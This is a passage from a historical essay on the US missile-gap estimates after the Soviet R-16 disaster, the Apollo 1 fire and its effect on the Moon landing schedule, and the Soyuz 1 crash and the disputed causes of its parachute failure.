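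The United States may have kept silent as a matter of policy. After the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, the newspaper columnists Allen and Scott wrote in *11 Cosmonauts Die in Space* that the United States did not officially announce fatal Soviet space accidents, and that officials were now thinking of giving their findings to Congress. The column is a poor source, since nobody has confirmed the eleven deaths in its title, but it agrees with Oberg about the American silence. One likely reason for the silence is that an announcement would have shown Moscow what American satellites and listening posts could detect.

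In the April 1961 estimate, the American agencies described the Soviet ICBM programme as "generally successful but careful", moving "at a deliberate pace rather than on a 'crash' basis". Six months earlier, Nedelin had ordered repairs to a fuelled missile so that it could fly before a holiday. The agencies were confident that they had detected nearly all the successful launches from the range but had only some information on failures, which may help explain the mistake. They also believed that every rocket launched there had used essentially the same booster, even though the R-16 had flown in February.

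The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, an estimate from September 1961, lists 39 launches from the range that year. Of these, 26 were of new types, and only about half of those 26 had succeeded. The declassified text does not mention the explosion, but the agencies judged that the failures had probably set the new missiles back, and they expected the first to be ready for use in the second half of 1962. The first R-16 units became operational on 1 November 1961, only six weeks after the estimate, so American intelligence had, if anything, overestimated the delay.

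### The missile gap

The number of Soviet missiles already in service mattered much more than the fate of one test missile, and the Americans had been wrong about that number too. In 1959 the intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 35 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961, according to a history released by the Department of Defense. In September 1961 they lowered their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, which meant that the mid-1961 projection had been between six and twenty times too high.

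This supposed Soviet lead was the "missile gap". John F. Kennedy used it in his 1958 Senate and 1960 presidential campaigns, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. He blamed complacency and "penny-pinching budget cutbacks" for the country's position. In its 1968 talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA acknowledged that its estimates had contributed to the crisis. But it traced the cause to the Soviet missile tests and space flights that began in the summer of 1957, and to their effect on officials, legislators and the public.

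In April 1960, before the R-16 exploded, a working group concluded, nearly correctly, that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was the test range. Its chairman briefed the director of the CIA, but the conclusion was hard to prove because the Soviet Union was so large that it had plenty of places to hide missiles. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986), Stoertz, who had worked on the CIA's estimates, explained that the U-2 spy plane could not search large areas. He said that the United States gained that ability only after Kennedy took office in January 1961.

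In three months of 1961, the agencies identified three ICBM bases under construction and found none at many of the sites they had suspected. By September they believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. In a later history, the CIA (1975) credited satellite photographs, intercepted communications and spies with ending the dispute in late 1961.

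### Would it have mattered if the Americans had known?

If Khrushchev had told the truth on 25 October 1960, American voters would have heard it two weeks before a very close presidential election in which one candidate was campaigning on the missile gap. They would have learned that the Soviet Union's next ICBM had not yet flown and that its first launch attempt had ended in disaster, but not how many R-7s were already in service, which was what the missile gap argument was about.

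The explosion left the Soviet Union at most about 20 launchers short, whereas the 1959 American projection of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was too high by at least 115. Even perfect knowledge of the accident would therefore have corrected only a small part of the error. The news might also have increased the error, because losing the missile commander in a rush to meet a holiday deadline would have made the Soviet government look as if it was racing hard.

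The correction of September 1961 is a better test of whether good news about a rival slows a country down. American officials learned that the Soviet force was a small fraction of what they had feared, yet they kept deploying ICBMs in 1962. This doesn't suggest that the R-16 explosion would have slowed them down. Many of the launch sites must have been under construction already, and cancelling them would have been difficult. Officials also had reason to expect the Soviet force to grow. The September estimate projected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, close to the 105 to 120 that a later estimate from the Office of the Historian gives for October of that year.

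The early American build-up therefore owed much more to Sputnik and inflated missile counts than to the explosion on Yangel's launch pad. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the missile gap also helped set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War. If so, Soviet secrecy probably sped up the race. American agencies noted that Soviet propaganda had carefully built up an image of great ICBM strength. Hiding the explosion helped protect that image, which frightened the Americans into building more missiles.

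### Hiding the accident and hiding its cause

The Soviet Union could not hide for long that there had been an accident, but it hid the cause for more than 28 years. A large explosion makes a noise and scorches the ground, and people far from the pad can notice the funerals and rush of flights that follow. Only people in the Soviet programme knew about the faulty control circuit and the mistaken order of steps, which were recorded in secret files. None of the early accounts that reached the West explained them. Outsiders soon knew that the death toll was high, but their figures ranged from about 100 to 300, and historians still disagree about it.

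To judge whether a competitor has fallen behind, a rival mostly needs to know that an accident happened and which missile it involved, while engineers need to know the cause to avoid the same accident. A government can admit an accident and still keep the most useful information secret. Soviet officials did this to some extent after Soyuz 1, but they hid the N-1 failures altogether.

The false story about Nedelin also made later Soviet announcements harder to believe. In December 1965 the CIA's *Current Intelligence Digest* (1965) reported on two obituaries of officials who had died suddenly the month before. One was a KGB chief, and the other, Bolyatko, had worked on missile equipment and had signed Nedelin's obituary in 1960. The Soviet press said Bolyatko had died in a car accident. The *Digest* mentioned Nedelin's supposed air crash and ran the item under "Possible Soviet Missile Disaster".

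## Did the Apollo 1 fire delay the Moon landing?

Apollo 1 was to be the first crewed Apollo flight, a test of the spacecraft in Earth orbit lasting up to two weeks. NASA planned to launch it on 21 February 1967. On 27 January a fire killed the crew, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, during a rehearsal on the launch pad, and no American flew in space for another 20 months.

But other parts of Apollo were late too, and the fire probably delayed the landing itself by a few months. Several people who worked on Apollo have even said there would have been no landing by 1970 without the fire.

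### The fire

Soon after one in the afternoon, the astronauts climbed into the command module, the cone-shaped cabin on top of the rocket, to practise the countdown. At the end of the countdown, technicians would unplug the spacecraft from its ground cables to see whether it could run on its own power. Because the rocket held no fuel, NASA did not class the test as hazardous and had no rescue team at the pad.

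Technicians sealed the cabin and filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, about two pounds more than the air outside. The day's schedule was to end with a drill in getting out of the spacecraft quickly. Trouble with the communications lines held up the test for hours, and technicians had not yet unplugged the spacecraft when the crew reported a fire at 6:31 p.m. Within about 20 seconds the pressure had split the cabin open. American Spacecraft's *Tragedy and Recovery*, a history of the accident, describes workers running in and out of the smoke for five and a half minutes before they got the last hatch off. By then the astronauts had died from breathing toxic gases.

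Pure oxygen made sense in space. People can breathe it at about 5 pounds per square inch, a third of normal air pressure, so the cabin walls can be thin and light, and the equipment doesn't have to balance two gases. Smithsonian magazine's *Apollo's Worst Day* traces the use of pure oxygen on the ground to Mercury, the first American spacecraft to carry people. Mercury's designers had meant to fill the cabin with ordinary air before launch to guard against fire. But in a 1960 test, nitrogen from the cabin leaked into a pilot's oxygen supply and he passed out, so the designers switched to pure oxygen on the ground as well. One engineer calculated that any fire in such a small cabin would burn itself out in a few seconds. Apollo's cabin was nearly six times as large. Its builder, North American Aviation, wanted a mixture of gases, but NASA overruled the company.

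Materials burn in oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch much as they do in ordinary air, but at 16 pounds most nonmetallic materials burn explosively, and even steel can catch fire. "We had all been blind to this problem," George Low wrote in *The Spaceships*. Low was deputy director of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston at the time of the fire and took charge of the Apollo spacecraft afterward.

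The cabin held about 70 pounds of nylon netting, plastic foam and Velcro. NASA limited how close such materials could be to anything that might ignite them, but nobody enforced the limits. Technicians had tested samples for flammability only at 5 pounds per square inch, and the materials burn at least twice as fast at 16.7. In August 1966 Joseph Shea, Low's predecessor, had told his engineers to walk through the spacecraft and clear out the flammable material. Workers at Cape Kennedy then added more. The next walk-through was due on 29 January, two days after the fire.

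The hatch had three parts, and the innermost one opened inward. Removing all three took at least 90 seconds. Once the fire had raised the pressure inside, nobody could have pulled the inner one open. NASA had stopped using hatches that could be blown open with explosives after one went off by accident in 1961 and sank Grissom's Mercury capsule.

Hilliard Paige, a vice president of General Electric, had also warned NASA about fire. In the autumn of 1966 he wrote to Shea that the safe record of earlier flights on pure oxygen should not reassure anyone, and that the first fire in a spacecraft might well be fatal. Shea asked his staff to look into it, and seven weeks later they told him the hazard was low. He sent Paige their study, but added by hand that if a fire started, "we do have problems".

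### What the review board found

NASA's administrator, James Webb, persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to let the agency investigate itself. Floyd Thompson, who ran one of its research centres, chaired the review board, and the astronaut Frank Borman was a member. About 1,500 people supported the investigation. They took apart a nearly identical spacecraft next to the burned one. They also rebuilt the cabin inside a test module and set it alight. The board finished its report of almost 3,000 pages in early April, about ten weeks after the fire.

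Investigators never established what started the fire. The most likely cause was a spark from a damaged wire below and to the left of Grissom's couch, where workers had repeatedly removed and replaced parts of the air supply equipment. But the fire there was hot enough to melt aluminium, and it destroyed the evidence. Investigators also found a wrench left in the wiring.

The board listed six conditions that made a spark so dangerous: a sealed cabin full of oxygen, combustible material, vulnerable wiring, pipes carrying flammable coolant, no quick way out, and no provision for rescue. The board thought the Apollo team had concentrated so hard on the difficult parts of space travel that it neglected ordinary safety matters that were just as important.

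NASA had more to repair because the board did not find the cause of the fire. If the board had traced it to one bad wire, NASA could have replaced that wire and others like it. As Low pointed out, not knowing the cause meant that several parts of the spacecraft were probably flawed, and NASA had to deal with all of them.

### Congress and the Phillips report

The chairmen of the House and Senate space committees agreed to put off public hearings until the board had reported, but the newspapers did not wait. Many reporters expected NASA to go easy on itself, and in February the Wall Street Journal ran a piece headlined "Haste in Space". *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, Apollo Explorer's history of the lunar missions, says critics asked whether the deadline was pushing Apollo out of control for no good reason, and whether there was really a space race to justify the hurry. When the board's findings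 came out, a New York Times editorial said that any high school chemistry student would have seen the danger.

The most damaging episode for NASA was its refusal to hand over a document. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, had reviewed North American's work and sent the company a scathing critique of its management. Senator Walter Mondale heard of this "Phillips report" and raised it in the hearings. Webb at first denied that it existed, which was partly excusable because Phillips had written his criticisms as notes attached to a letter, and neither NASA nor the company called them a report. But even after everyone knew which document Mondale meant, Webb and his colleagues refused to give it to the committees, arguing that publishing it could harm NASA's relations with its contractors. The refusal led to charges of a cover-up and drew attention to the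 fact that NASA had known for more than a year that its main spacecraft contractor was in serious trouble.

Thomas Baron, an inspector for North American Aviation, had written his own list of faults at the Cape. The company dismissed him three weeks before the fire. Some of his charges were based on gossip, but company officials later told Congress that about half of all his charges were well founded.

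Apollo's goal survived all this, partly because the board had criticized NASA so harshly. Invention & Technology's *Fire in the Cockpit!* observes that by the time Congress held its hearings in April, the board's report had greatly weakened the attack on NASA. The report also described failures that engineers could fix, and it gave no reason to think that landing on the Moon was impossible or that NASA had chosen the wrong way to do it.

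The astronauts also helped by telling Congress that they trusted the managers and the planned changes. On 17 April Borman asked the politicians to stop the witch hunt and get on with Apollo. It would have been hard to argue that the flights were too dangerous when the people who would fly them disagreed. By 10 May John Wydler, a congressman who had often criticised NASA, was saying that the agency had once received less criticism than it deserved and was now receiving more.

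Webb also cited the deadline many times during the decade to argue against cuts. His deputy, Robert Seamans, recalls in *Project Apollo* (2005) that Webb told committees that even a slight reduction in the budget would end the chance of landing in time. The deadline that critics blamed for the haste was therefore also one of NASA's best defences against budget cuts.

The fire added little to Apollo's total cost. According to NASA's *Effects of the Apollo 204 Accident on Schedule and Cost* (1968), an extract from a Senate committee report, the programme's estimated total cost rose by $472 million, or about 2 per cent, from $22.718 billion in 1966 to $23.190 billion in May 1967. The committee attributed the increase largely to stretching out the launch schedule. The accident had no immediate effect on NASA's 1967 financial plan or 1968 budget request, because the agency saved money while flights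 were suspended.

In 1969 George Mueller, the head of crewed space flight, told Congress that the accident had directly cost $410 million, mostly for changes to the spacecraft. The two estimates probably cover some of the same spending, so they should not be added together. North American had agreed not to charge for changes that resulted from the fire, such as the new hatch, but it did charge for other improvements.

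The Apollo 1 fire was an absorbed accident by the definition applied earlier to the R-16. NASA fixed the fault and kept the same goal and deadline, with nearly the same budget.

### Rebuilding the spacecraft

When Low took over in April 1967, the decade had 33 months left. NASA could have made a short list of repairs and flown again quickly, roughly what Shea wanted. Other senior managers insisted on reviewing the whole design, and Shea soon moved to a job in Washington.

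NASA also decided that no crew would fly in a Block I command module, the version that had burned. Block I was an early model for flights in Earth orbit. The later Block II had the docking equipment and tunnel that astronauts needed to reach the lunar lander. The decision showed some restraint, since NASA could have patched up a Block I craft and flown a crew in it. It also made sense for the schedule, because Block II was already well along in manufacture and a Block I craft could never have taken part in a landing.

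NASA's *55 Years Ago* calls the new hatch the most important change to the hardware. It was a single piece that opened outward, and the crew could open it in three seconds (five or seven in other accounts). On the launch pad, technicians would now fill the cabin with 60 per cent oxygen and 40 per cent nitrogen, and pure oxygen would gradually replace the mixture after lift-off. Engineers ran more than 3,000 laboratory tests on over 500 materials and replaced the nylon cloth with fire-resistant fabrics. They also replaced soldered aluminium pipes in the oxygen system with steel ones and shielded the exposed wiring. Then they built full-size models of the spacecraft and tried to set them on fire.

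Low thought the most important fault might have been poor control of engineering changes. Engineers made more than 600 changes to the Apollo 1 command module during construction and testing. The crew's training simulator fell so far behind these changes that Grissom hung a lemon on it.

NASA already had rules for managing changes, which Phillips had issued in a 1964 manual, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. Low added a Configuration Control Board of senior people, including the heads of engineering and flight operations and the chief of the astronauts. The board met every week, and Low made the final decisions. He writes in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that it met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969 and considered 1,697 changes, approving 1,341 and rejecting 356.

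The board's approval rate was as high as 79 per cent because, according to Low, reviewers had already weeded out most of the weak proposals and the board saw only changes that they considered essential for safety. It examined even minor details, including a small piece of plastic inside the astronauts' ballpoint pens.

Changes continued under the new system. Apollo Explorer notes that in August 1968 Phillips was still worried that the volume of changes at the Cape had put key objectives in jeopardy. The Apollo 7 command module is better evidence for Low's methods. When it reached the Cape in May 1968, inspectors reported fewer faults in it than in any earlier command module.

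### Was the spacecraft the last part to be ready?

Apollo 7 flew on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire and nearly 20 months after Apollo 1's planned launch. The Senate committee had forecast a delay of 17 or 18 months, and Mueller later gave Congress a figure of about 18. All these figures are for the first crewed flight. Apollo Explorer says only that the fire delayed the landing by "some unknown length of time".

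NASA's schedule from December 1966 showed a possible first landing in August 1968, and the first mission that planners definitely classed as lunar was due that November.

| Step | Plan before the fire | What happened | Slip from all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Saturn V flight, uncrewed | Early 1967 | 9 November 1967 | About 7 to 10 months |
| First crewed Apollo flight | 21 February 1967 | 11 October 1968 | Nearly 20 months |
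| First landing | August to November 1968 | 20 July 1969 | 8 to 11 months |

If the fire delayed the landing by the full 18 months, then without it Apollo would have landed in January 1968, at least seven months ahead of schedule. Large projects rarely finish early, and this schedule was already optimistic. The day before the fire, Mueller told reporters what NASA might do with its leftover Moon rockets "assuming that everything goes perfectly well", the phrase behind the title of the essay *Assuming Everything Goes Perfectly Well*. So the fire can hardly have delayed the landing by more than 8 to 11 months, and that figure includes delays from all other causes.

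How much of the delay was due to the fire depends on which part of Apollo was holding up the schedule. A list of Apollo's ten biggest problems survives from the week of the accident. Phillips had prepared it for a meeting of NASA and company executives, and Mueller presented it the day after the fire. It included late deliveries of the Block II command module, but also late deliveries of the lunar lander and the rocket's second stage, trouble with the lander's ascent engine, cracks in hydrogen tanks, the failure of a third stage, overloaded software, and funding.

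The Saturn V, the rocket that would carry Apollo to the Moon, was not ready to take a crew in 1967. The fire caused some of the delay to its first flight. The command module for that flight had already passed inspection, but inspectors reinspected it after the fire and found 1,407 errors. But the rocket's second stage had a difficult year of tests in 1966, and its engineers were still worried about it in June 1967.

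The first Saturn V flight, Apollo 4, went almost perfectly that November. The second, Apollo 6 in April 1968, suffered major failures that led to hardware changes and more ground tests. The next Saturn V did not fly until December. Without the fire, engineers might have found these faults a few months sooner, but they would still have had to fix them.

The lander was even later. In NASA's *The Spaceships*, Low describes how engineers set off small explosive charges in its ascent engine and found that the engine could start burning unstably and destroy itself. On the Moon, that would have stranded two astronauts. NASA had to bring in a different contractor to build a new engine. The lander first flew, without a crew, on 22 January 1968, and its computer shut down the descent engine too early. That August, the first lander meant for a crew was still having problems at the Cape, which was one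 reason NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon without a lander. Astronauts first flew a lander in March 1969, five months after Apollo 7, and the Moon landing came four months later.

By the end of 1968, the command module had been to the Moon and back, but the lander had not yet carried a crew. If the lander set the date of the landing, the fire delayed the landing by as long as it delayed the lander. American Spacecraft puts that delay at three to four months, for replacing flammable materials and improving the hatch, in addition to the lander's existing problems. Without the fire, and with the same series of test flights, Apollo might have landed in March or April 1969 instead of July.

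This is the best estimate that the dates allow, but it could be wrong in either direction. The fire may have caused less delay, because some of the fireproofing could have been done while engine problems were holding up the lander anyway. It may also have caused more, because from the spring of 1967 everyone building the lander knew that no crew would fly until 1968 at the earliest, and people tend to use the extra time they are given. If the command module had been ready a year earlier, managers would have pushed the lander's builders harder and might have accepted more risk. In that case, the lander was late in 1968 partly because of the fire, and the true delay was closer to the upper limit of 8 to 11 months.

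American Spacecraft interprets the same facts more favorably, saying the accident "bought time" for the lander, the Saturn V, the computers and the simulators to catch up.

### Did the fire make the landing possible?

Deke Slayton, who oversaw the astronauts, said America might never have reached the Moon without Apollo 1, because the investigation "uncovered a whole barrel of snakes". Walter Cunningham, who flew on Apollo 7, said the deaths "made it possible to land a man on the moon on schedule". Gene Kranz, a flight director, also credited Apollo's success to the three men's sacrifice, in a passage the writer Klein quotes.

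They have some good evidence. The spacecraft with the 1,407 errors had passed its inspection, so the inspections before the fire were clearly inadequate. NASA also intended to fill every later cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad, so each crew would have faced the same danger as Grissom's. A fire in 1968, on top of a fuelled Saturn V, could have destroyed the launch pad as well as the spacecraft and left very little time to recover.

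But these men had lost friends, and Kranz wrote of an unspoken promise that the deaths would not be in vain. Anyone who had made that promise would want to believe that the fire had saved the programme. They were also speaking after Apollo had succeeded. In January 1968, before the outcome was known, the Senate committee judged that the accident had reduced but not eliminated the chance of landing before 1970.

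Some of the improvements were also coming anyway. Block II corrected many of Block I's faults, and by the end of 1966 North American's work had picked up and its costs had stopped climbing. A 1963 study mentioned in Invention & Technology gave Apollo only about a 1 in 10 chance of landing by the end of the decade. Mueller responded by changing how NASA tested its rockets, more than three years before the fire, so the study adds little support to the argument.

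Whether the fire delayed the landing depends largely on what would have happened without it. If Shea's staff had taken Paige's letter seriously, NASA could have changed the hatch and the cabin atmosphere without losing anyone, and by that comparison the fire was pure loss. If the hazard had remained and caused a fire with a later crew aboard, the actual fire came at a fairly good time, because in January 1967 the Block II spacecraft was still in the factory and nearly three years remained before Kennedy's deadline. If the hazard had remained but never caused a fire, NASA might have landed a few months earlier in a more dangerous spacecraft.

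Nobody can say how likely that luck was. The same kind of test had gone safely before every Mercury and Gemini flight, but in smaller cabins. The board never found out what caused the spark, so nobody can estimate how soon another would have come.

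## Why did Soyuz 1 fly, and what did its crash cost the Soviet Moon programme?

Soyuz 1, the first Soyuz to carry a cosmonaut, took off on 23 April 1967, three months after the Apollo 1 fire. None of the three uncrewed tests before it had succeeded, and one had destroyed a launch pad. Soyuz 1 crashed the next day, killing its pilot, Vladimir Komarov.

Both Soviet Moon projects depended on the Soyuz spacecraft, built by Korolev's old design bureau, now under Mishin. The L1, the spacecraft for flying around the Moon, was a modified Soyuz. The landing project needed two craft to dock and a cosmonaut to climb from one to the other in a spacesuit, and the first crewed Soyuz mission was to rehearse this. Komarov would go up alone in Soyuz 1, and three cosmonauts would follow a day later in Soyuz 2. After docking, two of them would cross to Komarov's spacecraft and return to Earth with him.

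### Three failed tests

Engineers began testing the first flight model on the ground in May 1966. They expected to need 30 days but took four months and found 2,123 defects, according to Siddiqi's NASA history. When they dropped capsules from an aircraft, the parachutes failed in two of seven tests. Meanwhile, a deputy minister held a meeting in the assembly shop every morning and signed lists of bonuses for faster work.

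Soyuz could fly and dock automatically, so Mishin planned to launch two without crews and link them in orbit. The first took off on 28 November under the name Kosmos 133, which hid its purpose. Within 15 minutes it had lost nearly all the propellant for its docking thrusters and begun to spin slowly. Mishin cancelled the second launch. A backup set of thrusters then turned the spacecraft in the opposite direction to the controllers' commands. After nearly two days the controllers got it out of orbit by firing the main engine in short bursts, but it was heading for China, and an explosive charge on board automatically destroyed it.

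The second spacecraft was on its pad on 14 December when only some of the rocket's engines lit and the computers shut them down. Managers thought the rocket was safe and let workers return to it. About 27 minutes later, one of the pad's support frames knocked the rocket slightly off vertical. The escape system, a solid-fuel rocket for pulling the capsule away in an emergency, still had power. When its gyroscopes registered a tilt of more than seven degrees, it fired, and its exhaust set the fuelled spacecraft alight.

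The rocket took almost two minutes to explode, so nearly everyone had time to run. A Major Korostylev took shelter behind the concrete walls of the pad and died. Three days earlier, engineers had tested the escape system with the spacecraft's tanks empty, because they were not checking for fire. People were working around a fuelled rocket while part of its control system was live, as they had been with the R-16 six years before.

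The explosion left only one working pad for a mission that needed two launches on successive days. Engineers had to adapt it, which pushed the crewed flight back to March.

The third test, Kosmos 140, took off on 7 February 1967. It used up the propellant in its main orientation system in failed attempts to turn its solar panels to the Sun. The capsule survived re-entry but landed on the ice of the Aral Sea, far from the planned site, and sank. A badly fitted plug in the heat shield had left a hole about three centimetres by one in the capsule's base. Soyuz crews were not going to wear spacesuits during the descent, so the loss of air would have killed a crew.

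### Why most designers recommended a crew

In February and March 1967, Mishin asked representatives of all the organisations involved whether their systems were ready for a crew. Most recommended going straight to a crewed flight, although the obvious next step was another uncrewed test.

Many members of the State Commission supported a crewed flight because they believed that a cosmonaut could have brought Kosmos 133 home and corrected Kosmos 140's orientation faults by hand. The hole in Kosmos 140's heat shield would have killed a crew. Mishin's engineers had since removed the plug, made the shield in one piece and reinforced it, but the new shield had never flown.

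Asking each designer about his own system was also a poor way to judge the whole spacecraft. If ten essential systems each have a 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only about 60 per cent. Before a circumlunar test that September, many designers rated their own systems 99 to 99.9 per cent reliable, while Mishin gave the rocket and spacecraft together 60 per cent.

At least three people objected to the Soyuz 1 launch, according to Siddiqi's *Fifty years later* in The Space Review. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head in Mishin's bureau, thought the new heat shield needed more testing. The other two were generals, Alexander Mrykin of the leading space research institute and Anatoly Kirillov, a deputy chief of the launch site. The majority overruled all three, none of whom had suggested that the parachutes might fail.

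Some supporters of the launch also had doubts. On 14 April, the technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of the cosmonauts, had told a government commission in March that he was confident. On 15 April he wrote in his diary that he was not, although he had "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object". He wondered whether he simply missed Korolev's optimism.

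The people involved later denied that the leadership had explicitly pressed them to launch, but they were clearly under implicit pressure. No cosmonaut had flown for two years. May Day was approaching, and so was a meeting of communist leaders at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, where Leonid Brezhnev, now the Soviet leader, would have liked to present a success. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* reports that some Russian authors accuse Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party secretary who oversaw the rocket industry, of personally pushing Mishin to fly before the meeting.

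In a 1990 interview, Mishin said that "there never was a time when we worked in peace" and complained of ignorant officials shouting at exhausted people to hurry up. But he denied that the pressure had caused mistakes, saying that no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain of his own system. Mishin may have been sincere on both points, but a designer whose job might depend on pleasing Ustinov would have found it easier to feel certain of his system.

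Mishin's notes show Komarov himself pressing for crewed flights as soon as possible, which is evidence against another story, that Ustinov threatened to strip him of his rank and medals unless he flew. Chertok heard the same impatience for crewed flights from Yuri Gagarin, Komarov's backup. Kamanin even took some satisfaction in the failures of the uncrewed craft, because they suggested that Soyuz needed a pilot.

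### The flight

Soyuz 1 took off at 3:35 a.m. Moscow time. Soon after reaching orbit, Komarov reported that he could see a solar panel through the right porthole but not the left. The left panel had snagged on the spacecraft's insulation and stayed folded.

Even when the other panel faced the Sun, it supplied only 12 to 14 of the 23 to 25 amperes that the spacecraft needed. With only one panel open, the spacecraft was lopsided, so it kept drifting out of position, and Komarov used up propellant trying to correct it. The sensor that found direction from the Sun and stars had fogged up. A second system, which sensed charged particles around the spacecraft, was unreliable because thruster exhaust disturbed it.

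The State Commission at first kept preparing Soyuz 2, and somebody proposed that its spacewalkers pull the stuck panel open. RussianSpaceWeb puts the official cancellation at 10 a.m., about six and a half hours after Komarov's launch, although Siddiqi's earlier account puts it that evening. The Soyuz 2 cosmonauts were bitterly disappointed and accused the commission of "excessive caution and indecisiveness".

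Komarov now had to get home before his batteries ran out. To leave orbit, he had to point the spacecraft in the right direction and hold it there while the main engine fired. Early on 24 April he tried to orient it using the particle sensor, but the spacecraft passed through a region with too few particles to detect, and the control system blocked the engine. He then tried to orient the spacecraft by hand and reported that the thrusters did not seem to be working.

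By this time Komarov had power for perhaps one or two more orbits. Gagarin, at the control centre in Crimea, read him instructions for a procedure no cosmonaut had practised. Komarov was to line the spacecraft up by eye against the Earth's horizon in daylight and let the gyroscopes hold it steady through the night side of the orbit. When daylight returned, he would check the alignment and start the engine.

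The attempt worked, and the engine fired for 146 seconds just before 6 a.m. The lopsided spacecraft then swung about eight degrees off course, which ruled out a guided descent, but a crew could survive the rougher unguided one. Komarov had brought a malfunctioning spacecraft out of orbit largely by hand, and Kamanin flew to Orsk expecting to meet him there.

During the descent, a small parachute opened and slowed the capsule to about 40 metres per second, or 144 kilometres an hour. It should then have pulled out the main parachute, but that was stuck in its container. When instruments detected that the capsule was falling too fast, they released the reserve parachute. The capsule would normally have dropped the other two parachutes first, but because the main one was jammed, the small one stayed attached. The reserve came out underneath it, tangled, and never filled with air.

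The capsule hit the ground at 6:24 a.m., travelling at about 40 metres per second. Its landing rockets, which should have fired just above the ground, exploded after the impact and started a fire that destroyed the capsule. An autopsy found that Komarov had died on impact. For three and a half hours Ustinov could not find out what had happened to him.

### Two explanations for the jammed parachute

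Investigators of the landing, led by Viktor Utkin, the director of a flight research institute, concluded by 20 June that air pressure had jammed the main parachute in its container. The container sat inside the cabin, which was kept at sea-level pressure. When the container's lid came off at high altitude, the pressure inside it fell, and the higher cabin pressure squeezed its walls inward. They gripped the main parachute too tightly for the small one to pull it free.

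None of the three earlier attempts could have revealed the fault that killed Komarov. Kosmos 133 blew up before it needed its parachute, and the December spacecraft never reached space. Kosmos 140 did land by parachute, but the hole in its base that worried everyone in February had let the air out of the cabin, so no air pressure squeezed the parachute container. At least four drop tests had gone well, which the investigators put down to chance.

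Another explanation circulated among the engineers. Before the flight, workers at the bureau's factory coated both spacecraft with heat-resistant material and baked them to harden the resin. The parachute containers were apparently in place without covers, so resin vapour settled on their inside walls and left them rough and sticky. Workers who knew about the mistake kept quiet to protect themselves, and the official report left it out.

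In his NASA history, Siddiqi called the factory explanation the more likely one. The Space Review covers the objections in more detail. When Chertok published the story in the 1990s, some factory workers angrily insisted that they had fitted the covers. Eduard Korzhenevsky, a senior designer, told Chertok that the parachute was crammed so tightly into its container that it would have stuck even without resin. Mishin believed for years that somebody had packed the parachute badly. *Investigation into the Soyuz-1 accident*, on RussianSpaceWeb, says the exact culprit remained in question for decades.

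The factory explanation would account for the successful drop tests if the test capsules had not gone through the chamber in the same state. But it depends on recollections that other witnesses deny, and Chertok found nobody who could remember why the covers were missing. The official explanation can be right only if four tests succeeded by luck. A tight fit, a rough wall and outside pressure could also have combined to jam the parachute.

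On either account, Soyuz 2 had the same defect. If Komarov's solar panel had opened, Soyuz 2's three cosmonauts would have joined him in orbit the next day, and all four would almost certainly have died on the way home.

Utkin's investigators recommended a larger, conical container with polished walls, and a separate way to release the small parachute. Polished walls would have helped whichever explanation was right. Fyodor Tkachev, whose institute had designed the parachutes, lost his job in 1968 after two more test failures, although he would not have been to blame for the crash if the factory explanation was right.

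One more uncrewed flight would very probably have exposed the problem without killing anyone, provided that the capsule's base stayed intact and workers had prepared it the same way as Soyuz 1. The engineers would still have had to redesign the parachute system. Much of the time they spent on this after April 1967 was therefore due to the bad parachute rather than Komarov's death.

### Komarov's last words

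The best-known story about Soyuz 1 is that Komarov died screaming at the people who had sent him up, while American listening posts recorded him. In some versions, his wife said goodbye from the ground, or the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wept over a video link. Time magazine repeated reports of intercepted transmissions in which Komarov cursed the designers and said the capsule was heating up.

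The recordings of the flight, which survive in a Moscow archive, do not support any of this. They are almost complete and include the crucial exchanges with mission control. The Space Review quotes from the last exchange, in which Komarov told the ground, "I feel excellent, everything is in order." He then thanked everyone and started to report that the sections of the spacecraft had separated, but the signal broke up.

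It also seems unlikely that anyone could have heard him during the final fall, because the antennas for that stage ran along the parachute lines and neither parachute had opened properly. The hatch had an antenna too, but nobody was within its range.

The best evidence for the legend comes from Boris Pokrovsky, an official in the Soviet tracking service. He wrote in 1996 that a few days after the crash he had listened to a tape from West Germany and made out the words "I'm dying" through the noise. But he thought the recording came from one of the last orbits, when Komarov was telling the ground that he felt fine. The rumours have persisted even though most of the secrecy has ended, and Astronomy's *April 23, 1967* (2026) still describes the details of the flight as shrouded in disagreement and hearsay.

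### What Moscow disclosed

TASS announced Komarov's death about 12 hours after the crash, and he had a state funeral at the Kremlin Wall. The Soviet government had hidden the deaths at the R-16 pad, but it could hardly have hidden this one because it had announced the flight while he was in orbit.

TASS still misled the public. While Komarov was struggling with the solar panel, it reported that he was carrying out his programme successfully and in a cheerful mood. After his death it said that he had completed the programme and that the lines of the main parachute had twisted when it opened at seven kilometres, but the main parachute never opened. TASS did not mention Soyuz 2, which had been due to launch the morning he died.

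Outsiders guessed some of this. Before the launch, Western newspapers had carried rumours of a docking. The CIA learned from Komarov's radio traffic that his spacecraft had three seats, two of them empty, and thought the Soviets might have dropped plans for a second spacecraft because of technical problems.

### Eighteen months without a cosmonaut

The next cosmonaut to fly, Georgy Beregovoy, took off in Soyuz 3 on 26 October 1968, 18 months after the crash. The Americans had resumed crewed flights after the Apollo 1 fire only 15 days earlier.

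Mishin's engineers kept launching uncrewed Soyuz craft in between. Two of them, Kosmos 186 and 188, launched in October 1967 and carried out the first automatic docking. Both then failed to make a guided landing, and Kosmos 188 destroyed itself on the way down. The engineers tried again with another pair in April 1968.

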